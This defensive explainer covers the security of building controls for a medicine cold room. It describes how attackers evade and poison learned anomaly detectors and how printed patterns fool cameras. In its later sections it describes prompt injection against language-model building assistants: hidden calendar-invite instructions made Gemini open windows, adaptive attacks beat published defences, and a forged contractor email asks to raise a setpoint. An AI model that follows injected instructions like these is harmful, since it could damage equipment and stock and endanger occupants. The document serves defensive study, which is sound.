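The white-box attacker cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing the readings of four sensors. The researchers chose these four as the most useful for the attack because an unrestricted attacker changed them most often. An attacker confined to the sensors of one controller is more realistic but did about as well, cutting recall to 0.12 with full knowledge of the detector and to 0.36 without it.

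Replaying old readings from only some sensors can make an attack easier or harder to detect, so an owner can't rely on a detector to catch it. In the WADI dataset, replaying 30 sensors made the attack easier to detect, because yesterday's readings from those sensors contradicted today's from the other 52. Replaying only four sensors, however, lowered recall to 0.44. Erba and colleagues' conclusion that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings therefore does not always hold for WADI. It is roughly true of their other dataset, a simulated water network, where replaying 25 of 43 readings raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94.

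The black-box attack took about 5 ms per reading, so it would have enough time to work in a cold room that reports once a minute. Using a different kind of neural network in the detector did not stop the attack, because two other designs also failed to detect the same false readings. A tenth of the normal WADI recordings, or about a day and a half of data, was enough to train the concealing network.

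The researchers also ran the detector live on the testbed, where it caught four of five manipulations. When they repeated the manipulations while falsifying the sensor readings, it caught none. The simulated attacker could change every reading, so the trial shows that concealment works in real time but not that falsifying a few sensors would have been enough to evade detection.

### Why another study found detectors hard to evade

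Kravchik and Shabtai reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took 18 attacks with falsified sensor readings from recordings of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, and used the detector's gradients to search for false readings that it would not flag. The search succeeded when the detector modelled a single water-level sensor, but once the detector modelled a second sensor too, the search could avoid detection only by dropping the false water level meant to drain the tank. They concluded that operators can trust such a detector's decisions.

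The two studies differ mainly in where the false readings go. Erba's attacker can send one set of values to the controller and another to the detector, so causing physical damage and concealing it do not interfere with each other. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker sends the same false value to both, so it must be wrong enough to mislead the controller but plausible enough to evade the detector. Zizzo and colleagues' attacker hid an overflowing tank by falsifying only the readings sent to the detector.

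Both attackers are plausible in the cold room. Someone who takes over the local controller can run the compressor at will and send the detector false readings, as Erba's attacker does. Someone with a radio transmitter outside the room can shift the sensor's signal before anything reads it, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. Wiring the detector directly to the sensor is worthwhile because it stops the first attacker from falsifying the reading at the controller, which leaves them with options closer to the second attacker's.

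Still, Kravchik and Shabtai's result is less reassuring for a cold room than it sounds. It rests on a failed search through recordings, and they did not test a live plant. They also report that the search always failed when false readings could differ from the true ones by at most 0.05. Draining a tank requires large changes to the readings, but changes of up to 0.04 are enough to bring the cold room down to 2 °C.

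The physical clue is also faint. If the attacker makes the reading 1.5 K too high, the room settles at 2.5 °C. The temperature difference between the room and its surroundings grows from 20 K to 21.5 K, so the compressor works about 7.5% harder. Surroundings 1.5 K warmer than usual would have the same effect, so a detector that uses the compressor's power also needs a trustworthy reading of the temperature outside the room. Even then, door openings and deliveries could easily hide a 7.5% change.

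### Adding rules and training on attacks

Many plants also check their readings against fixed rules. One of the 23 rules for SWaT requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the first tank's level is at or below 500 mm. A similar rule for the cold room could raise an alarm if the compressor runs for an hour without the temperature falling.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether an attacker could get past a learned detector and a set of rules at the same time. Existing attacks had limited success once the rules were in place. When the team added a search over combinations of valve and pump states, the attack got past the rules and still reduced the detector's accuracy by around 50% on average. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector's neural network but could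 learn only whether a given set of readings passed the rules.

The rule checker's pass-or-fail answer helps the attacker, so the checker should not return it to every device on the network. Hiding the answer won't help much against an attacker who has studied the same product on a bench, unless the installer has added rules specific to the site. Such rules take little effort to write and are hard to guess from a manual.

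Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training can help detectors. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply, because a detector trained on normal behaviour has no attacks in its training data. Jia and colleagues tried it and found that it seldom helped unless the attack involved large changes.

Pasikhani and colleagues had somewhat better results, which also show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. On a liquid-mixing testbed, their machine-learning attacker delayed control messages by fractions of a second to wear out valves and spoil the mixture. They tested it against five neural detectors, which detected random delays with a recall of 0.84 to 0.99. The table gives the range across the five detectors for the attacker's cautious strategy.

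| What the attacker knew | Recall before adversarial training | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | 0.69–0.70 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Its general type and how it prepares data | 0.28–0.37 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Everything | 0.001 or less | 0.05–0.07 |

Adversarial training helped most against the partly informed attacker, who did not know the detector's parameters or threshold but could receive a noisy signal of whether it had raised an alarm. The retrained detectors still missed at least half of this attacker's activity and more than nine-tenths of the fully informed attacker's. The paper's best combination of defences, which added a detector trained by reinforcement learning to several others, had an average recall of only 0.52 across the attacks.

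A delay of up to 150 ms would make no practical difference to a cold room that acts every five minutes, so this attack is not a serious threat there. The effect of the attacker's knowledge is more relevant, because buyers of a widely sold detector should assume that attackers can find out at least its general type, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. Keeping the alarm threshold and the site's settings confidential is worth doing, but the detector shouldn't be the only defence.

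### Checking the cold-room sensor against a second one

A second temperature sensor makes detection much simpler. Suppose the owner installs one beside the control sensor, with its own wiring, and compares the two every minute. A single disagreement means little, because readings are noisy, but a lasting disagreement means that one sensor is wrong. A cumulative sum measures how long and how far the readings have disagreed:

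$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+d_t-k\right)$$

Here d_t is the difference between the two readings and k is the slack, the amount of disagreement allowed. The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of d_t reversed, detects errors in the other direction.

With k = 0.5 K and h = 5 K, a false offset of 1.5 K adds 1 K to the sum every minute, so the alarm comes after five readings. An offset of 0.5 K adds nothing and never causes an alarm.

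| False offset | Added per reading | Readings until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 K | 0 | Never |
| 0.6 K | 0.1 K | 50 |
| 1.0 K | 0.5 K | 10 |
| 1.5 K | 1.0 K | 5 |
| 3.0 K | 2.5 K | 2 |

Adding the offset gradually does not help the attacker much. If the offset grows by 0.5 K an hour, the sum stays at zero for the first hour and reaches 5 K about 35 minutes later, when the offset is only 0.8 K.

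The check also limits what an attacker can do who knows every detail of it. To avoid an alarm over T readings, the total of d_t − k has to stay below h, so the average offset must satisfy

$$\bar{d}<k+\frac{h}{T}$$

For a ten-hour night with 600 readings, the limit is 0.5 + 5/600, or about 0.51 K. The attacker can exceed the slack for a few minutes and then wait for the sum to fall, but the average stays under the limit. A room with a 10-hour time constant responds mainly to that average. With an ordinary thermostat, the true temperature would average between about 3.5 and 4.5 °C, and a compressor swing of half a degree would widen the range to between 3 and 5 °C. None of the learned detectors above has a guarantee like this.

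The guarantee depends on the second sensor being accurate. If it normally reads 0.3 K higher or lower than the control sensor, the attacker gains 0.3 K in one direction and loses the same amount in the other. The technician should calibrate the two sensors together and subtract any constant difference.

Sensor placement can also cause false alarms. If the control sensor hangs near the coil and the other sits among the medicines, a defrost might warm the first by 2 K for 15 minutes while hardly affecting the second, which would add 22.5 K to the sum and trigger an alarm. Placing the sensors side by side would avoid this. So would pausing the check during defrosts, but the pauses should come only at fixed times and last no longer than a normal defrost. Otherwise, an attacker who can start a long defrost, as in the French shops, could switch off the check, which would be worse than a false alarm.

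### When the two sensors share a network

Now suppose both sensors send their readings over the same BACnet network, without authentication. An attacker on that network raises the setpoint to 12 °C and reports 4 °C from both sensors. The room warms to 12 °C, but the difference between the readings stays at zero, and so does the cumulative sum. Adding ten more sensors to the same network would not help, because the attacker could falsify their readings too.

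Other shared parts can have a similar effect, so the owner should trace both signals all the way to the person who receives the alarm.

| What the two sensors share | What an attacker could do | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the room | Falsify the control sensor | Alarm if the average offset exceeds about 0.5 K |
| An unauthenticated network | Send the same false reading from both | No alarm |
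| The local controller | Take it over and report anything | No alarm |
| The same amplifier design, side by side | Shift both signals with one transmitter | Alarm only if the two shifts differ enough |
| A computer that compares them | Change the threshold or block the message | No alarm reaches anyone |

Authenticating the messages would help only with the second row. Separate wiring for the second sensor, a different type of sensing element and an alarm that dials out by itself would deal with most of the other rows. These measures cost more than a software detector, but the owner of a single cold room would probably find them easier to afford than a specialist to maintain a neural network.

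A learned detector can still be useful alongside this check, because comparing two thermometers can't detect that the compressor is wearing out or that someone is scanning the network. In a building with hundreds of ordinary rooms, the owner may also be unable to justify a second sensor in each.

### What corrupted training data does

Attack data can get into a detector's training set by mistake, without any skill on the attacker's part. Someone may export a month of data without knowing that it includes an attack, or mark the wrong hours as maintenance.

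Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect of corrupted training data on 11 detectors, using data from SWaT. They added recorded attack readings to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its size, and then tested each detector on clean data. In some runs they picked the attack readings at random, and in others they chose those closest to the average normal state. Adding random noise to some of the normal readings made little difference at the level they tested.

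The table gives results for seven of the detectors. The last column is the largest fall in F1 across all types and amounts of corruption.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its surroundings are | 0.876 | 0.660 |
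| Plain autoencoder | Reconstructs one set of readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training example | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Reconstructs from a few main patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The LSTM autoencoder was the best detector with clean data, but adding 1% of randomly chosen attack readings cut its F1 from 0.881 to 0.440. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that describes the data by its main patterns of variation, scored 0.813 with clean data and never lost more than 0.045.

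Much of the difference comes from how these methods work. The nearest-neighbour detector classifies a reading as normal if it is similar to just five training examples. It learned from a sample of 50,000 points, so 1% contamination would add about 500 attack readings, enough to give many attacks five close neighbours. PCA finds patterns across all the data together, so a small share of unusual points has less influence.

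The figures may overstate the danger, because the corrupt readings came from the same series of recorded attacks as the test. A detector trained on data containing one attack might still catch a different one. But Ozbek and colleagues did not design the corrupt data to do as much damage as possible. They cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular, so PCA's stability in this test does not show that it is safe against a skilled attacker.

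PCA's stability makes it a sensible starting point for the cold room. Kravchik and Shabtai also recommend trying PCA before a neural network. On SWaT, their version, which analysed several consecutive readings together, reached an F1 of 0.879, against 0.844 for their autoencoder. Ozbek's PCA detector trained in 1.5 seconds, while the LSTM autoencoder took 140 seconds. However, with clean training data, PCA missed 31% of attack readings, compared with 20% of attack sequences for the LSTM autoencoder, so the owner would give up some sensitivity for stability.

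A month of one-minute readings contains 43,200 data points, and 1% of them cover only a little over seven hours. If the attacker in the second threat statement shifts the sensor for a single night and nobody notices, about 1% of the next monthly training set will be corrupt.

The alarm threshold may be even easier to corrupt than the network. Suppose the owner sets it as in Erba's detector, so that 99.5% of the training errors lie below it. If 1% of the training readings come from an attack and have the largest errors, about half of them will be below the new threshold. The detector would then miss a repeat of the attack about half the time, even if the network had learned nothing from the corrupt readings. Ozbek and colleagues avoided this problem by setting thresholds on clean data with every attack labelled, which building owners rarely have. Kravchik and Shabtai's method has a related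 weakness because it divides by the largest training error, which a single corrupt reading can increase.

### Detectors that keep retraining

Owners can't avoid the problem by training a detector only once, because sensors drift, seasons change and tenants move walls. Kravchik and Shabtai found that several SWaT sensors behaved differently in the test recordings than in the training recordings, and that one version of their detector worked better when they updated its statistics with the newer data.

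Frequent updating lets an attacker change what the detector classifies as normal in small steps. Ozbek and colleagues cite two studies by Kravchik and co-workers on poisoning attacks against detectors that retrain while the plant is running.

Suppose the cold room's detector accepts a change of 0.4 K from whatever it last learned, and retrains every night on the previous day's readings. An attacker shifts the sensor by 0.4 K on Monday, and by Tuesday the detector treats the new relationship between temperature and compressor power as normal. The attacker adds another 0.4 K each day, reaching a total of 1.6 K on Thursday without triggering an alarm. Monthly retraining would slow the attack to about three months but would not prevent it.

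Comparing every new model with a fixed reference does prevent it, because the shifts then add up instead of being measured from zero each time. The two-sensor check already works this way. An engineer chose its slack and threshold, so an attacker can't change them by supplying data. This holds only if the system doesn't automatically recalibrate the two sensors to agree.

### A procedure for retraining

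Ozbek and colleagues call for controls on the integrity of training data but give no procedure. A procedure for the cold room could work as follows.

1. Record where the data came from. For every batch, the system stores which sensors supplied it, which network and software it passed through, who exported it and when. It also stores a cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals later changes to the file. The fingerprint can't show that the readings were true in the first place, so the record should include the second sensor's readings for the same period.
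2. Keep a protected reference set. The owner collects it while a technician is checking the room with a calibrated thermometer, and stores it where neither the controller nor the detector can write. It should cover summer, winter, defrosts and deliveries. It also needs some test attacks, such as offsets of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 K added in software to copies of the normal readings, with the compressor's power adjusted to match.
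3. Require a person to approve retraining. New data waits for a fixed period, perhaps four weeks, so that staff can remove any days on which an attack or a fault later comes to light. The person who approves it should not be the one who exported it.
4. Compare the old and new models. Both run on the reference set and then side by side on live data for a week or two. The owner rejects the new model if it misses test attacks that the old one catches. If only the old model raises an alarm on live data, someone finds out why before the change goes ahead.

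A statistic that Kravchik and Shabtai use to discard unstable sensors could help with the third step. It measures the area between the cumulative distributions of two sets of readings. If every value in one set is 1.5 K higher than in the other, the area is 1.5 K, so the owner can set a limit in kelvins.

The owner would have to apply the statistic to the difference between the two sensors, which changes during an attack on the control sensor. The distribution of the control sensor's own reading hardly changes, because a good thermostat keeps bringing the false reading back to 4 °C. The comparison should also cover one night at a time, because a 1.5 K shift that affects 1% of a month's data moves the monthly figure by only 0.015 K.

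With this procedure, the detector will be out of date for at least four weeks after a real change, such as a new door or a different stock layout, and may raise false alarms during that time. The owner will also need a new reference set after any major alteration. An attack in progress while the technician collects that set would corrupt everything that follows, which the calibrated thermometer is meant to prevent.

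### The burden of false alarms

A detector offers no protection if staff ignore it, and even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If a detector scored each room once a minute with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would produce about 526 false alarms per room each year, or 288 a day across a site with 200 rooms. If each took ten minutes to check, the work would take 48 hours a day, or the full shifts of six people.

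The detectors in the published tests had higher false alarm rates. Erba's misclassified 1% of normal readings in the recordings, which would multiply all these figures by ten. In the live trial, it raised two ten-minute false alarms during seven hours of normal operation. At that rate, 200 separate installations would have nearly 1,400 false alarms a day.

False alarms often come in runs, which reduces the number of separate incidents. If each run lasted ten minutes, the 288 daily alarms would become about 29 incidents a day. With one real attack a year on the whole site, staff would still check more than 10,000 false incidents for each real one.

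It makes more sense to base the threshold on the number of alarms that staff can handle. If the site can deal with one false alarm a day, the detector may raise a false alarm on only one in 288,000 scores. Kravchik and Shabtai similarly fix the largest acceptable number of false alarms on normal data, then look for the lowest threshold and shortest confirmation time that stay within it. The owner can then measure recall at that setting, which may be much lower than the figure the supplier advertises. A longer confirmation time also has to fit within the time to harm.

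A lasting disagreement between two sensors in the cold room justifies calling someone at night, because one of them must be wrong and the stock may be at risk. If the difference between the sensors varies randomly from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 0.3 K, this noise alone will practically never bring the cumulative sum to 5 K. A sensor that has drifted by 0.6 K will bring it there in 50 minutes, but that sensor needs a technician anyway. An unusual score from a learned detector could wait until morning, unless it coincides with a physical sign such as a stopped compressor.

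Attackers can also cause false alarms. Jia and colleagues point out that small changes to normal readings can make a detector report an attack that is not happening, which reduces confidence in it. After a week of such alarms, a facilities manager may raise the threshold or switch the detector off. Changing the threshold should therefore require the same approval as retraining the model, and a sudden rise in false alarms should be investigated in its own right.

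## Protecting cameras and language-model assistants that operate building equipment

Cameras and language-model assistants take their inputs from people and the outside world, so an attacker can deceive them without reaching the control network. A printed pattern in front of a camera or an email to the facilities office may be enough. Authenticated messages and separate wiring help protect the cold room's thermometer, but they don't prevent these attacks, because the deceptive content is already in the scene the camera records or the email the assistant reads.

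### How a printed pattern misleads a camera

An attacker with access to a digital image can change every pixel slightly. In front of a real camera, the attacker can usually only add something to the scene, such as a poster or a patterned shirt. A physical adversarial pattern can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so its area is the limit, not ε. It also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers allow for this by optimising the pattern p over many simulated views:

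$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[L\big(f(x\oplus t(p)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is the scene, f is the model, y is the correct output and L measures the error. Each t is a random change in size, angle or brightness, and ⊕ pastes the changed pattern into the scene.

Simulated views don't capture everything, and adversarial patterns often lose strength once printed. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes a 1 m by 2 m poster designed to confuse a model that labels every part of an image. The attack was much weaker in the real world. Results from digital images alone are therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable an installed camera is.

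### Counting people, detecting fire and opening doors

Of these three uses, people counting has the most direct evidence. In *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting* (2021), researchers designed a pattern using one counting model and tested it on another. They printed it at widths of 5 to 40 cm and took 110 phone photographs from 1 to 5 m away, in scenes ranging from empty to very crowded. The average error was 135 people. However, these models were for estimating crowds, and a ceiling camera in a meeting room has a different view and far fewer people to count.

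Undercounting people is also worse than overcounting them. Suppose a ventilation system supplies 10 litres of outdoor air a second for each person it counts. If a pattern adds 100 imaginary people, heating the extra air by 20 K takes about 24 kW, which is expensive but hardly dangerous. If the system instead counts five people in a 200 m³ room that holds 30, it supplies 50 litres a second instead of 300. With each person breathing out about 19 litres of carbon dioxide an hour, the concentration would rise from about 950 to 1,600 parts per million in 20 minutes. The room would become stuffy, and airborne infections would spread more easily. According to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, the crowd-counting pattern made models overestimate, so it's poor evidence that an attack could cause undercounting.

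Video fire detection suits large or open spaces (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Video Smoke Detection Based on Deep Saliency Network*), but there is little evidence about attacks on it. *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024) argues that a useful test pattern has to take account of the surrounding scene. That paper deals with outdoor smoke, so its results are a weak guide to how a camera in an atrium would perform. Hiding a fire with a pattern looks difficult because smoke moves and spreads across the picture. Covering the lens is much easier, so the system should treat a blocked or frozen picture as a fault.

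An attacker at a door with face recognition wants the camera to accept them as someone else. Holding up a photograph of an employee, or following an employee through the door, is simpler than designing patterned glasses or make-up to fool the camera. The patterned designs become worth the effort only once the owner has stopped the simpler methods. A door reader also controls the lighting and distance, so an owner can't tell from an attack's success on ordinary photographs whether it will work at the door.

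### Which camera defences help

Adversarial training prepares a model for patterns like those it trained on. *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting* (2021) compared it with randomised ablation, which runs the model on many copies of a picture with most of the pixels removed from each. A pattern can influence only the copies that keep some of its pixels. The attack covered less than 6% of the picture and severely degraded the crowd-counting models. On attacked pictures, the average error was 30 people lower with ablation than with adversarial training, and on clean pictures it was five lower.

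Ablation can also provide a certificate, but not against a pattern covering 6% of the picture if it keeps pixels at random and needs most copies to miss the pattern. More than half the copies would include part of the pattern once each kept 12 pixels, and even 12 pixels are too few to count a crowd.

A liveness check looks for signs that a real person is present, such as depth, movement or the way skin reflects infrared light. It can stop someone who holds up a photograph or a phone screen. It may not stop a live person wearing patterned glasses, and it does not protect people counting or fire detection. Many liveness checks are learned models themselves, so they need testing against attacks too.

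A second kind of sensor is often the better defence, because the attacker then has to produce two different physical effects. For example, a carbon dioxide sensor would expose a camera's serious undercount of the people in a meeting room. For fire, the benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors. Suppose a camera misses 10% of fires, a smoke detector misses 5%, and their misses are independent. A system that raises the alarm when either sensor detects a fire would miss 0.5% of fires, while one that requires both to detect it would miss 14.5%.

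| Rule for raising the alarm | Fires missed normally | Fires missed if an attacker blinds the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.5% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 14.5% | 100% |

Requiring a camera and a smoke detector to agree before the fire alarm sounds reduces false alarms, but it also lets anyone who can fool the camera stop the smoke detector from setting off the alarm. Either device should therefore be able to trigger the alarm on its own. Door entry should require both a face and a card, because the danger is that the door opens for the wrong person. An attacker who has fooled only the camera would still need a card. This arrangement is safe only if people can always leave freely from the inside.

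### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that material to make the model follow them. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant, because the instructions can arrive in an email, a tenant's complaint or a supplier's manual.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the input, which works because database commands have a strict grammar. Ordinary language doesn't, so software can't reliably mark where the instructions end and the data begins.

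Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that prompt injection can operate physical equipment. They connected their own accounts to smart-home devices, then sent those accounts calendar invitations with instructions hidden in the titles. Google's Gemini assistant read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events. The instructions were to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use the home controls. In separate demonstrations, Gemini opened the windows, turned on the boiler and switched on the lights.

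The attack used the delay to get around one of Gemini's protections. Gemini used separate agents for the calendar and the home, and the calendar agent could not start the home agent directly. But the calendar agent's output went to a central model that could start either agent, so the instruction stayed there until the user's next message.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks and rated ten as high risk or worse, including all three on the home. Their videos prove that the attacks worked, but not how often. The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring the user's confirmation for more sensitive actions, including device control, and improving its filters for malicious instructions and suspicious links. It then reran the original attacks with variations and said the defences held. Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the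 attacks had opened real windows.

### What assistants for commercial buildings can do in 2026

Some commercial assistants mainly provide information. Trane's *Smarter Building Insights with AI* describes ARIA, which diagnoses faults and recommends maintenance. Memoori's *Siemens AI Strategy in Smart Buildings* lists four Siemens agents that answer questions, guide users, write documentation and build dashboards. A hidden instruction could make such an assistant give bad advice, but the advice would have no effect unless a person acted on it.

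Some language-model assistants can change building settings. 75F's *One Chat Window. AI Help, Live Support, and Full Building Control* says users can ask its assistant, Saffron, to heat an office to 72 °F for two hours or put the building in holiday mode. The announcement mentions no approval step. Saffron also reads photographs of equipment nameplates and updates the building's records from them, so an attacker might be able to give it an instruction by writing it on a sticker.

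Johnson Controls (2026) says its OBI assistant carries out approved workflows, such as placing work orders, with humans in the loop. A separate product adjusts setpoints automatically, according to Johnson Controls' *OpenBlue Intelligence*. This division is sensible as long as the assistant can't send instructions to the other product.

Noda, whose software repairs faults unattended, recommends setting an agent's permissions according to risk. The agent could correct a drifted setpoint by itself, but would need approval for changes that the owner considers important for cost, comfort or safety. The same kind of change can be trivial in an office and serious in a medicine store, so the owner should set permissions by room and equipment as well as by type of action.

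NEXUS's *Your BAS, controlled by ONE Prompt* advertises an unreleased assistant that shows the old and new values before every change and asks for approval. It also says the assistant will never use BACnet's seven highest command priorities, which it describes as reserved for life safety and critical systems. That limit helps keep the assistant from overriding smoke control, but it wouldn't protect the cold room, where a command at ordinary operator priority is enough to spoil the medicines.

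Owners can also connect a general-purpose language model to building equipment. The free *BACnet MCP Server* on PyPI lets a model read and operate BACnet devices through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. Tridium, which makes the Niagara building platform, is adopting the same protocol and promises "governed" access, according to *Niagara 5, Cloud Evolution, and the Shift Toward Intelligent Buildings* (2026). A connector for Trane controllers on Glama, a directory of such tools, is read-only unless the installer enables setpoint changes. That default is worth copying because it prevents the model from changing setpoints when an owner only wants reports.

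### Why defences inside the model are not enough

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden content. Attack success rates were near zero in the original tests of most of these defences, but those tests used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr's team instead adapted its attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program proposed texts, scored the results, kept the most promising and tried again. More than 500 people also competed to beat the defences.

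The table shows how often automated attacks succeeded against some of the prompt injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate model | Above 90% |
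| PIGuard | Also screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first row and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

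Many of the successful texts resembled routine office instructions. They might cite a company policy that required an extra step before the task. A filter that blocked all such text would also block real work orders, which contain many required steps.

These results cast doubt on part of the remedy that Nassi and colleagues proposed for Gemini. They estimated that a combination of measures would make the attacks unlikely, because an attacker would need a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. They did not test this estimate, and the people in Nasr's competition needed no such cluster. One of the proposed measures, comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without outside data, also resembles MELON.

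Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, the filter's confidence score. Someone attacking a building by email gets much less feedback, although they could practise on a copy of the same product. Filters still stop some crude attacks, so they are worth having as an extra layer of defence.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in which adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so the model resisted some attacks consistently. But if an assistant reads every incoming email, an attacker can make 100 attempts with almost no effort.

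### Restricting which data can trigger which action

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a hidden instruction, and to use ordinary software to control what the model may do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two kinds of access control. One tracks where information came from, and the other checks each action against a policy.

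*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) explains a design that uses two models. A privileged model plans the task and operates the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and returns values, such as a date or a temperature, but can't operate anything. Instructions hidden in the text can therefore corrupt a value but can't add an action. The CaMeL system extends this design by labelling each value with its origin, so software can refuse to use an untrusted value in a sensitive action.

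Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of office assistants while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It processed nearly three times as much text, which costs money, but the added delay hardly matters for a request that can wait a few seconds.

In one experiment, Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules, reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get past it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%, and the system called the language model about 15 times as often. The experiment used one small, weak model and one handwritten attack, so a better attack might succeed more often. The researchers who ran it also work for a company that is building this type of defence.

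Some of Progent's overhead came from using a language model to write and update the rules during each task. A building assistant needs far fewer kinds of action than an office assistant, so an engineer could write fixed rules in advance. This would remove the extra model calls and the chance for an attacker to deceive the model that writes the rules.

Having a person confirm each change is simpler, but people get tired of it. If a large site made 60 changes a day and each took 30 seconds to check, someone would spend half an hour a day checking them, or more likely approve them without looking. If only changes to safety functions needed approval, there might be two a week, and the person would have time to check them properly.

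| Design | What a hidden instruction could still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Mislead the person who reads the answer | Staff make every change themselves |
| Confirmation of every change | Succeed when someone approves without checking | Delay and tiredness |
| Fixed rules for each action | Cause any action that the rules allow | Refuses valid requests that nobody foresaw |
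| Separate reading and planning models | Corrupt the values passed between them | Struggles when a message has to determine the next step |

The difficulty in the last row directly affects building maintenance, because an emailed work order is untrusted text whose purpose is to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these designs, and the usual response is to ask a person.

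### An emailed work order for the cold room

An attacker posing as the refrigeration contractor might email a request for the assistant to raise the cold room's setpoint from 4 to 7 °C overnight because of compressor work. A simple setpoint limit might let this through, since 7 °C is within the permitted range of 2 to 8 °C. But if refrigeration then failed, the room would reach 8 °C in 10 × ln(17/16) hours, or 36 minutes, instead of 134. The attacker could therefore send the email first and stop the compressor later, making the 80-minute response too slow.

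A restricted design could handle the request as follows.

1. The mail system labels the email as untrusted, even if the address is familiar, because an attacker may have forged it or taken over the contractor's account.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and fills in a form with the room, the temperature, the start and end times and the work order number. The form accepts only a room from a list, numbers and times. If the email also contains an instruction to unlock a door, the form has nowhere to put it.
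3. Ordinary software looks up the work order in the maintenance system. If there is no matching order, it rejects the request and tells the facilities manager. This check is worthless if the maintenance system creates orders automatically from incoming emails, because the attacker's email would then confirm itself.
4. The software applies a rule that an outside message may propose a change to the cold room but may not trigger it. The same rule could let a similar email change the lighting in a meeting room.
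5. The manager receives a confirmation screen that the software produces from the form and its own records, without any text from the email or the model. It shows the old and new setpoints, the end time, the outside origin of the request and the fall in the time to harm from 134 to 36 minutes. The manager calls the contractor on the number in the contract, not the one in the email.
6. If the manager approves, the software writes that one value and restores 4 °C at the end time. The assistant has no password that would let it write anything else.

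A genuine request might take ten minutes this way instead of a few seconds, which is acceptable for a change to the cold room that happens a few times a year. The manager might also move the stock first or ask the contractor to work when someone can watch the temperature.

The design doesn't protect against bad advice. If the manager asks the assistant whether 7 °C is safe, and the assistant has read a false supplier's notice that recommends it, no software rule will catch the wrong answer, because answering doesn't operate the equipment. The manager should get the permitted temperature range and the time to harm from the cold room's own records.

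## Limiting what a misled model can do

An owner can limit what a learned controller does when it is misled, much as the work-order design limits the language model. Protections range from a thermostat that cuts power to a heater to a mathematical proof about the controller and the building together. Whether a protection works against a falsified sensor depends mostly on whether it uses that sensor.

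### Cut-outs that no software can override

The simplest independent limit for the cold room is a thermostat, wired in series with the defrost heaters, that has its own sensing element and opens the circuit when it gets too hot. If the thermostat acts at once, forcing the heaters on does no more harm than switching the refrigeration off, and the time to harm rises from 41 minutes to 134, or from 26 to 87 after a hidden 1.5 K offset.

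In practice the gain depends on where the sensing element sits and what happens after it trips.

| Heater cut-out | Time to harm | After an 80-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 min | 39 min too late |
| On the coil, trips almost at once | 134 min | 54 min to spare |
| In the room, trips at 6 °C | 91 min | 11 min to spare |
| On the coil, but resets itself | 86 min | 6 min to spare |

The last row assumes that the cut-out closes again whenever it cools, so the heaters run a quarter of the time and the room tends towards 34 °C. A cut-out that stays open until someone resets it by hand avoids this.

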